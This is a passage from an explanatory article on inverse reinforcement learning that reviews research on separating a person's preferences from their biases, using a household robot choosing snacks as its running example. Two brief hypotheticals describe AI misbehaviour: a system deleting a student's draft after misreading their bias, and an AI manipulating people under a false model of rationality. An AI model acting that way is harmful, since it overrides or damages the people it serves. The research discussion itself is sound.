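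The improvement depended on how well the detector recognised each type of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types it recognised at least 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four types where it did little better than chance. The test questions also had correct answers, which a choice of snack does not. If the robot used β = 0.24 for evenings of crisps and β = 1 for evenings of fruit, it would favour fruit by 53 to 1, the same as a robot with the correct model. If it used β = 0.5 for crisps instead, it would still favour crisps. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of a person's choices to discount risks paternalism.

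### Signs that the model is wrong

The robot can look for misspecification in its choice model by checking for patterns in the *residuals*, the differences between what it predicted and what happened. If the model is right, the residuals should look random however the robot divides up the evenings.

Suppose the resident had a snack before nine on 50 of the hundred evenings and after nine on the other 50. A model that predicts crisps 70% of the time expects crisps on 35 evenings in each group, give or take about 3. If the actual counts are 25 before nine and 45 after, the total is still 70, but the hour clearly matters and the model leaves it out. The robot could make the same comparison for mood, as long as it doesn't judge the resident's mood from the snack.

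The packet's placement can leave an even clearer pattern. Suppose the resident keeps the packet in the cupboard for 20 evenings while guests are staying, and eats crisps on 6 of those evenings, when the model predicted 14. The robot can also calculate a separate posterior for each situation. The 30 evenings with the packet beside the chair give odds of 163,000 to 1 in favour of crisps, and the 20 evenings with it in the cupboard give about 3,000 to 1 in favour of fruit. A single posterior for all 50 evenings would give odds of 55 to 1 in favour of crisps, which would hide this disagreement.

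A lasting preference between two snacks should not reverse when someone moves a packet, so two confident and opposite posteriors are a strong sign that the model is missing something. They don't show which posterior reflects what the resident values. The packet may be a temptation, or the resident may have been eating fruit to impress the guests. The pattern could also be a coincidence. If the robot tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the record, it should expect about one to produce a difference that would arise by chance only one time in 20. It should therefore check any pattern against new evenings.

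The robot's estimate can also change abruptly as it observes more days. Steinhardt and Evans describe a simulated person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A robot that assumes Alice is noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the ninth, the robot's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started, because the robot now attributes all nine days of behavior to noise. A robot that allows that Alice may give too much weight to the immediate unpleasantness of the task never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

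Some wrong models make few wrong predictions. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A robot that thinks they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, noisy rationality fitted their behaviour closely and the estimate of β was stable. But almost every reward function fitted equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which was true.

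The warning signs also appear only if conditions vary across the record. If the packet has been beside the chair every evening, and the hour and the resident's mood make no difference, the robot can't compare evenings under different conditions. A gap of 0.85 in favour of crisps then predicts crisps on 70% of evenings, and the errors show no pattern.

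## Whether behaviour alone can separate preference from bias

Suppose the robot suspects its choice model is too simple and considers two explanations of the snack record. In the first, the resident values crisps above fruit by 0.85 and has no bias. In the second, they value fruit above crisps by 1 but feel a *pull* of 1.85 towards whichever snack is in view. The pull changes what they pick but not how much they enjoy it. The packet is always beside the chair and the fruit always in the kitchen, so crisps come out 0.85 ahead either way. With β = 1, both explanations predict crisps on 70% of evenings.

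The two explanations have equal likelihoods whatever the resident eats, so the record can't help the robot choose between them. If the robot starts with even odds, it will still have even odds however many evenings it observes. This time the robot can't find the right explanation even if it is on the robot's list. This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one hypothesis.

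Many other explanations fit as well. If u is how much the resident prefers crisps to fruit and b is the pull towards the packet, then

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b)))

The record determines only the sum, u + b = 0.85. A resident who prefers crisps (u = 3) but tends to avoid whatever is in view (b = −2.15) would produce the same record.

Moving the packet to a cupboard would separate the first two explanations, since one still predicts crisps on 70% of evenings and the other on only 27%. But this works only if a snack is worth the same to the resident wherever it is. Someone who loves crisps within reach but doesn't much care for crisps they have to fetch would change their choices in the same way as someone who was no longer tempted. So we also need to know whether the robot could tell a preference from a bias if it had seen the resident in every possible situation.

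### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their biases. They suppose that an observer already knows the person's complete *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. This observer could predict every action and would learn nothing more from watching.

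Their argument treats the policy as the product of two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is a choice model that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy π if

p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, at least one planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. The robot could suppose that the resident loves crisps, hates crisps, or cares only about keeping the fridge door shut, and some planner would turn each of these into exactly what the resident does. Conversely, if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules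 out only the planners that could never produce π.

Researchers already knew that the same behaviour could fit several reward functions. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, and others disappear if the observer watches someone act optimally in enough different environments. The new ambiguity arises because the person may not act optimally. Observing more environments may not remove it, since the complete policy already describes what the person does in every environment.

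The robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. *Regret* is the value lost by not taking the best available course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, if the true reward function could be anything, every course of action risks at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the robot has to bring either crisps or fruit, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always brings crisps, they may be worth −1 when fruit is worth 1, which is a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin to choose, its average regret could still be as high as 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

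### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, and the robot could do the same with a *simplicity prior*, which gives simpler explanations a higher probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

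They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the policy perfectly but miss the point of asking what someone values.

| Pair | What the resident values | How they choose | What this implies about their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | They follow the policy regardless | No choice is better than any other |
| Greedy | Whatever they do has a reward of 1, and everything else 0 | They pick the highest immediate reward | Every choice is ideal |
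| Anti-greedy | Whatever they do has a reward of −1, and everything else 0 | They pick the lowest immediate reward | Every choice is a mistake |

The policies in the paper contain no randomness, but they can still represent a resident who eats crisps on some evenings and fruit on others, because a situation can include everything that has happened before.

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. A program that describes a compatible pair can produce the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Describing a degenerate pair takes only the policy and a few more lines of code. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and each of these steps adds 10. Then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,020 bits.

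Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the policy, so do −p and −R, because −p treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign and the two reversals cancel out. In the snack example, the reverse of "fruit is better by 1, with a pull of 1.85" is that the resident likes crisps more by 1, tends to choose the snack they like less, and feels the same pull towards the packet. This also gives crisps on 70% of evenings. The reversed pair needs hardly any extra code, since a program that looks for the smallest value is about as long as one that looks for the largest.

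Opposite rewards can also fit someone more sensible than the reversed resident. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but here both lead her to call.

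If we could see the steps of Alice's reasoning, we might be able to tell which explanation is right. But we would have to know what each step meant, which is much harder with a human brain than with a program whose variables have helpful names. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help in practice, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour in this way.

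### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate and reversed pairs exist. They also prove that these pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the steps between pairs in short programs. They acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stood for the correct pair and every other pair took millions of symbols. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

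A pair that is "nearly as simple" as another can still be far less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all, by as little as 20 bits, the robot could strongly favour it over a degenerate pair.

Much therefore depends on the paper's further claim that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If a sensible pair were 100 bits longer, the simplicity prior would put odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it, and no amount of observation would change those odds. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. They point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

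They argue that a sensible pair has to describe human biases in great detail. In one experiment they cite, people's bids for goods were affected by the last digits of their social security numbers. This is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in a particular person.

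This argument is incomplete because the policy has to include the same details. The shortest program that reproduces everything the resident does must also reproduce their anchoring. If people's brains combine something like values with something like a planner, that program might contain both, in which case the sensible pair would be no more complex than necessary.

Their next argument addresses this more directly. A sensible pair must also specify which of the resident's choices are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. Under the degenerate pairs, the answer is trivial because either no choices are mistakes or all of them are. If no short calculation can extract the sensible answers from the policy, the sensible pair must contain information beyond the policy.

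Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. A 1984 study by Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Such judgements seem to depend partly on who is judging, although a short calculation might still be able to reproduce them.

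Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. As Armstrong and Mindermann accept, this is weak evidence that none exists, since people may have missed it.

The problem also remains under some other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Favouring simple reward functions doesn't exclude it either, because its reward function is the simplest possible, and favouring simple planners still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is simple. The robot could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that used the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

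### How people judge one another

People attribute preferences and mistakes to each other all the time, and their judgements often agree. If two neighbours heard about the packet beside the chair, both might suspect the resident was giving in to temptation. Such agreement seems to show that the problem can be solved.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. The neighbours could not have reached their conclusion from the resident's behaviour alone, so they must share some assumptions beyond a liking for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning premises about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The link to norms comes from David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. Here, the behaviour is what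 happens, and the reward function describes what ought to happen.

Agreement between people is encouraging for a designer because it suggests that they share assumptions that a robot could copy. It doesn't show that those assumptions are right, since two neighbours who made the same mistaken assumption would also agree. The assumptions may also be hard to write down, just as social skills come easily to most people but are difficult to program.

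Evans and colleagues built some of these assumptions into a model that allows for false beliefs and for one form of inconsistency over time, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards. The model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple map. A few actions were often not enough to identify a single set of preferences. In those cases, the model still covered the range of explanations that people gave for the same actions. This supports the idea that people rely on similar assumptions, but it also shows that human observers may be left with several explanations.

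### Getting a unique answer by restricting the model

Economists regularly get a single estimate of preferences from behaviour by deciding in advance which explanations to allow. Without such restrictions, a person's policy contains fewer numbers than the preferences and beliefs behind it, so the observer has too few equations to solve for the unknowns, as with the sum of u and b. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the economists' methods alongside those AI researchers use.

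One restriction is to assume that the person's beliefs match the facts, so the observer can estimate those beliefs by measuring what happens. Another is to assume that the reward depends on only a few features, such as a drink's warmth and caffeine. A third is to fix the reward of one action in every situation and measure the others against it. When the whole reward is reasonably obvious, the observer can work out beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers simply want to win the game, and inferred from the direction of their serves how they thought each direction affected their chances.

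These restrictions are useful, but they don't solve the resident's problem, because the standard economic model has no biases. It assumes that people choose what is best for them and that any apparent randomness in their choices comes from reasons the observer can't see. Applied to the snacks, it gives a gap of 0.85 in favour of crisps. This answer is unique only because the model assumes there is no pull.

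A good fit doesn't show that the restrictions are correct. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the snacks, this gives −0.36 for crisps and −1.20 for fruit, again about 0.85 apart. With this method, as with the greedy pair, we assume that the person values whatever they do. If the resident loves coffee but avoids it at night because it keeps them awake, we would infer that they don't much like coffee.

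Some ambiguity remains even if the robot knows the resident is noisily rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, when choices have several steps, behaviour doesn't reveal exactly how the reward is spread across them. Suppose the resident fills the kettle and then drinks the tea. They might get a reward of 2 from the tea, or 1 from filling the kettle and 1 from the tea. If they don't mind waiting, they would behave the same way in both cases. But if the robot fills the kettle for them, they lose nothing in the first case and half their reward in the second.

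This problem is milder than an unknown choice model, since both residents enjoy having tea. An unknown choice model can leave the robot unable to tell whether the resident likes crisps or fruit more. This problem is also easier to solve. Rawat and Rust describe a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that the reward can be identified up to a constant if the person is observed in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects.

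A less restrictive approach allows for certain imperfections and estimates them together with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* for language models playing three games in which individual and group interests conflict. In their choice model, a player can discount the future, plan only one step ahead on some turns, repeat earlier actions, and occasionally choose at random. The utility function covers the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

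The joint model predicted new choices better than models that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This suggests that it found something stable, but good predictions can't show that it divided the behaviour correctly between preferences and imperfections. The two explanations of the snack record, for example, predict equally well. A more relevant test compared the inferred preferences with the 24 profiles the researchers had used to tell the language models what to care about. They broadly matched, although with differences between models and games. A household robot has no such profiles to check its answer against, and the study doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

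Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs assumptions about the planner and the reward function that come from somewhere other than the behaviour. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would let the observer infer the rest from enough data.

### When prediction is enough

When a robot only needs to predict what a person will do, for example to have a cup ready at eight, a degenerate pair of preferences and biases works as well as a sensible one.

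Some predictions about new situations are also safe. If the shop starts selling better fruit, raising the utility of fruit by 0.5, both explanations of the snack record put crisps ahead by 0.35 and predict that the resident will eat them on 59% of evenings. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of such predictions remain valid even when the observer can't identify the person's preferences and beliefs. But the robot can't use this forecast to decide whether to recommend the better fruit. On evenings when the resident switches from crisps to the better fruit, they get a snack they value more if they prefer fruit, but one they still value less if they prefer crisps.

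Other changes, such as moving the packet to the cupboard, make even the predictions uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can happen with an AI system that always does what it believes is best and correctly understands the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its success depends partly on the patient's blood pressure. The observer knows exactly how it behaves with ordinary patients. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two models of how the treatments work fit everything the observer has seen, but the best treatment for these patients differs between the models.

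The paper also gives a test for when an observer can rule out at least one decision. Ruling one out tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the original data. The results are about AI systems, but a similar difficulty could arise with a resident who starts taking a medicine that reacts with caffeine. An observer can't tell from the record of their evenings what they believe about the risk.

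Learning values also has a different purpose from predicting behaviour. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them. He compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. The two explanations of the snacks predict behaviour equally well as long as the packet stays where it is, but they call for opposite actions if the aim is to satisfy the person's preferences.

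### A prior over preferences and choice models

A common proposal is to give an AI a prior over human preferences and let it learn from there. Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that such a prior is of little use by itself, because almost all of the problem lies in deciding how to update it. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of the resident's actions under each possible utility function u:

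P(actions | u) = Σ P(actions | u, c) × P(c | u)

Here c is a choice model, and the sum is over all the choice models the robot considers. Without a prior over them, the sum is undefined, and the robot can't learn anything about u from the actions.

What the robot needs instead is a *joint prior*, P(u, c), which gives a probability to each combination of a utility function and a choice model. It can then update them together:

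P(u, c | actions) ∝ P(actions | u, c) × P(u, c)

Suppose the resident is equally likely to prefer crisps by 0.85 or fruit by 1, and either has the pull of 1.85 or has none, which makes four combinations. A resident who prefers fruit and has no pull would eat crisps on only 27% of evenings, and one who prefers crisps and has the pull would eat them on 94%. If the resident eats crisps on 70 of a hundred evenings, the robot can practically rule out both. The original two explanations remain, a preference for crisps without the pull or a preference for fruit with it, and their relative probabilities are still those set by the robot's prior.

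If the robot began by thinking that 10% of people have the pull, whatever their tastes, it will now be 90% sure that the resident prefers crisps. If it began with 60%, it will be 60% sure that the resident prefers fruit. In both cases it started with even odds on the two preferences and saw the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from what it assumed about biases.

Separate priors for preferences and biases may not be enough either, because a person's biases can be related to their preferences. Suppose 60% of people who prefer fruit have the pull, but only 10% of people who prefer crisps do. After the same hundred evenings, the robot would assign a 60% probability to the resident preferring crisps (0.5 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.6).

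Armstrong considers the rule that people know their own reward function and are noisily rational. It tells an AI exactly how to update, but it is false, and he argues that almost any preference prior combined with it will lead to bad results. Some commenters dispute his related claim that an AI using such a rule would have a reason to manipulate people. It is true that people are biased and have an imperfect idea of what they value, but Armstrong calls this "massively underdefined", because an AI would need to know how their idea is imperfect and which biases they have. He says a joint prior containing this information would be essentially the same as the assumptions needed to get around the result about simplicity.

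Part of the prior could come from research on how common and strong particular biases are. But such research often depends on normative assumptions. To call anchoring a bias, for example, researchers have to judge that someone's social security number should not affect what they pay for chocolate.

The robot could also use records of people whose goals are already known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. These records give direct evidence about a choice model, but to use that model at home, the robot has to assume that the resident chooses snacks in much the same way as people carry out an assigned task.

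The robot could also ask the resident. But the answers are behaviour too, so the robot needs a model of how they relate to what the resident values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values. They also consider theories that treat many biases as a good use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. These theories could suggest which choice models are likely, but they are extremely difficult to apply, and they assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject.

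A designer who sets the probability of the pull at 10% or 60% is therefore making both an empirical claim and a normative one. Data from other homes could show how often people eat whatever snack is in view and how much this changes when someone moves it. Treating the effect as a bias also assumes that a snack's position doesn't change what it is worth to the person who eats it.

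## Building particular biases into the model of the person

Once a designer has decided what counts as a bias, they can add it to the choice model with an adjustable strength, which the robot infers along with the resident's utilities. The pull towards whatever snack is in view was a simple case, modelled by adding a single number to one option. Researchers have built more detailed models of impatience, false beliefs, inattention, short foresight and inexperience. Each model makes predictions about many situations, so a varied record of choices can provide evidence against it.

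### Temptation and delay

Some people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their minds and take the $100. Evans and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which reduces the utility U of an outcome according to its delay d:

discounted value = U / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only 55 today, so the person prefers $100 today. A month ahead, the $110 is worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23, so the person prefers the $110. *Exponential discounting*, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, multiplies the value by the same factor γ for every step of delay. It can't produce this reversal of preference, because bringing both rewards a day closer changes their values in the same proportion.

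Suppose crisps are worth 4 to the resident and fruit is worth 6, but the fruit takes five minutes to fetch and peel. We measure delay in five-minute steps and set k = 1. At a quarter to nine, the crisps are three steps away and the fruit is four, so their values are 1 and 1.2, and the resident plans to have fruit at nine. At nine, the crisps are beside the chair and the fruit is still one step away, so their values are 4 and 3, and the resident eats the crisps.

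In this model, the resident prefers fruit because 6 is greater than 4, whatever they choose at nine. This is a normative assumption that gives the resident's plan priority over their later choice.

### Whether the person expects to be tempted

What an impatient person does also depends on how well they predict their own choices. A *naive* planner assumes that they will later rank the options as they do now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that they will be tempted and plans around it. In the model, both choose by noisy rationality:

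P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and EU is the discounted expected utility. The last term covers everything that follows, starting with the next situation s′ and the action a′ the person expects to take there. A naive planner predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if the future choice would look as distant then as it does now, whereas a sophisticated planner uses a delay of zero, because the choice will be immediate when the time comes.

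A naive resident sits down beside the packet, intending to get up for fruit. A sophisticated one might put the packet in the kitchen cupboard at a quarter to nine. Crisps will then take five minutes to fetch as well, so at nine they will have a value of 2, compared with 3 for fruit. If the effort of putting the packet away subtracts 0.1, the plan has a value of 1.1 at a quarter to nine. Leaving the packet out has a value of 1, because the resident knows they would eat the crisps.

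### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

In Evans and colleagues' model, each hypothesis is a complete description of a person. It includes their utilities, their beliefs about the world, whether they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and the values of k and β. A program uses Bayes' rule to compute a joint posterior over these hypotheses. To find the probability that the person prefers fruit, the program adds the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses in which fruit has the higher utility.

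A small version of this calculation can explain a puzzle in the snack record. With the packet beside the chair, the robot was confident that the resident preferred crisps, and with the packet in the cupboard, it was confident that the resident preferred fruit. Suppose it now compares two hypotheses that are equally likely at the start. In the first, the resident is impatient, as described above, and values fruit at 6 and crisps at 4. In the second, the resident has no bias and values fruit at 3 and crisps at 4. With β = 1, both hypotheses predict crisps on 73% of evenings with the packet beside the chair, so those evenings don't change the odds. With the packet in the cupboard, the first predicts crisps on 27% of evenings and the second still predicts 73%. The resident ate crisps on 6 of those 20 evenings and fruit on the other 14, which gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the first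 hypothesis. Impatience can therefore account for both halves of the record, although other biases, such as the pull, could too.

Evans and colleagues applied the full model to journeys around a small map with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one journey, a person takes the shortest route to the café but turns into a donut shop on the way. The other branch is closer to where they started, so the route is inefficient whether they want a donut or a vegetarian meal. If the person knows the map and the branches are identical, the model infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, the café must have a higher utility than the donut shop, because they set out for it, but not so much higher that they would have resisted the donuts.

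In another journey, the person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting donut shop, as a sophisticated planner would. But if the noodle shop is closed and the person may not know it, they could have been heading there and settled for the café. The joint posterior keeps both explanations and links the person's liking for noodles to their belief about the shop. The more they believed it was open, the stronger the evidence that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the journey provides no evidence about how much they like noodles.

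### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In one example, the same person makes three journeys, eating at the donut shop twice and taking the long route to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59, with a margin of error of 0.05, that the person prefers the café, even though they chose donuts more often. Temptation can explain the two donut shop visits, but a preference for donuts cannot easily explain why the person took the long route. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. If the prior makes very erratic behaviour less likely, the probability that the person prefers the café rises above 0.59.

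Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two journeys that suggested the person preferred the café. They then saw either the journey that ended in a donut shop or the detour, and rated several explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the donut shop journey and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

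Another 71 people saw similar journeys without that history and wrote their own explanations. This time, they gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation. For example, the person might not have known about the nearer donut shop, or might have liked the other branch more. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each journey. Similarly, a robot that has watched someone for months could have good reason to explain tonight's choice differently from a robot that has just arrived.

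For the three journeys, 27 of 50 people (54%) inferred a preference for the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula gives about 14 for 50 yes-or-no answers. Either margin includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people share the model's conclusion, though it does show that many don't simply count choices.

The choosers were invented, as in Jern and colleagues' experiment, so agreement with human judges shows only that the model's explanations seem natural to people. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

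### When the right model still leaves the answer open

A robot might not be able to find out what the resident values even if it knew exactly how they discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this case mathematically in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extending noisy rationality to naive and sophisticated planners, and to a *resolute* planner who sticks to the original plan.

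In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefits. With k = 1, buying and then exercising has a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A resolute person exercises anyway, a naive one buys the membership and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it.

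For both naive and sophisticated planners, many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. This kind of ambiguity was fairly mild in the kettle and tea example, but hyperbolic discounting makes it more serious. The impatient resident may get 6 from eating the fruit and nothing from peeling it, or 3 from peeling it and nothing from eating it. At nine o'clock, fruit has a discounted value of 3 in both cases, so the resident makes the same choices wherever the packet is. Without discounting, fruit is worth more than crisps in the first case (6 against 4) and less in the second (3 against 4).

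Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour but has a different best course of action under exponential discounting. The main exception is when the exponential rate discounts the next step by exactly as much as the person does, which for k = 1 would require γ = 0.5. Unlimited data of the same kind would not help the robot choose between these reward functions.

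The theorem doesn't cover how plausible the alternatives are. A designer might reasonably assume that nobody gets all their enjoyment of fruit from peeling it, just as Evans and colleagues assume that restaurants provide the utility in their model. The result also concerns behaviour in one environment, so it leaves open how much a robot could learn by watching the same person in several.

### Learning the bias from data

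Building in the wrong bias can be harmful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting two weeks of work, and misses the deadline. A system that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

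The researchers tested whether a system could learn the bias instead. They represented the person's way of planning as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. The same procedure can also adjust the rewards while the network stays fixed.

As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then try two alternative additions:

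- **Some rewards are known.** The system learns how the person plans from tasks where it knows what they want, and uses this to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The system first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both on simulated people moving around grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, naive or sophisticated, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. All four methods used the same kind of network.

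| Assumption about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Close to optimal, with the bias learned | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |

Learning the bias scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming noisy rationality. When the system knew no rewards, it still needed to assume near-optimality. Without the initial training on a perfect planner, its score fell to 2.6%.

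The network also planned poorly, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. For an optimal person, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned the bias. The exact calculation also beat those networks for noiseless naive and sophisticated people, scoring 96% to 97% although it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Identifying the best square was often enough in this task, and these people's behavior usually revealed it. With noisy versions of the same people, the exact calculation scored only about 48%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 98% to 99%.

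These are results for a 2019 network, and a better planner would reduce the loss. The amount of data needed is a more lasting problem for a household robot. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the person would do at every point on a grid. Even if one evening counted as a full demonstration, a robot would need almost 22 years to collect that many. The assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks may also fail at home, since people can have different biases when choosing snacks than when paying bills.

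### Overlooking an option

The resident might also eat crisps because they don't think of the fruit. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a person who plans with a simplified picture of the situation and acts as if nothing else were there. The probability that the person uses picture C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

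V(C) is how well things actually turn out if the person acts on the picture C, n(C) is the number of objects in it, and H(C) is the attentional bias. Without a bias, people tend to notice the objects that matter for their plans and leave out the rest. The bias makes them notice certain kinds of object more or less than they otherwise would.

Suppose fruit is worth 2 and crisps 1, and the resident always has at least one of them in mind. A picture scores 1 if it contains only fruit, and 0 if it contains only crisps or both snacks. The resident thinks only of crisps on 21% of evenings, and eats fruit on the rest. If we add a bias of −2.16 to every picture that contains fruit, they think only of crisps on 70% of evenings, but still choose fruit whenever they have both in mind.

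To infer the biases, the system considers every picture of the scene the person might have had in mind, calculates how likely each one makes the person's actions, and finds the biases that best explain what the person did. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, who each made 125 short drives and differed in how readily they noticed ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The system recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but not the bias for parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias. A bias may therefore be hard to detect in the situations where acting on it would do the most harm.

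The researchers also fitted ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to one inattentive driver, who crossed two icy patches about equally often because they tended not to notice ice. With the ordinary method, this had to be modelled as a liking for ice, although the noise and the discount rate could also be adjusted. In this case, the wrong explanation led to visibly worse predictions. The simulated driver was more erratic, mostly avoided one of the patches and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

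In a more realistic simulator, based on recorded traffic, the method recovered three attentional biases from 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. But in all of these tests, the system knew the true rewards when it inferred the biases. A household robot would need to know what the resident values before it could use the method, unless the method were extended to infer values and biases together. The drivers also kept the same picture of the road throughout each drive, whereas a resident might notice the fruit halfway through the evening.

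### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person may plan carefully at eight o'clock and think only of the next few minutes when tired at ten. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow for this by training several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. Each planner adds up the rewards for a fixed number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything beyond them. A separate network then decides how much weight to give each planner:

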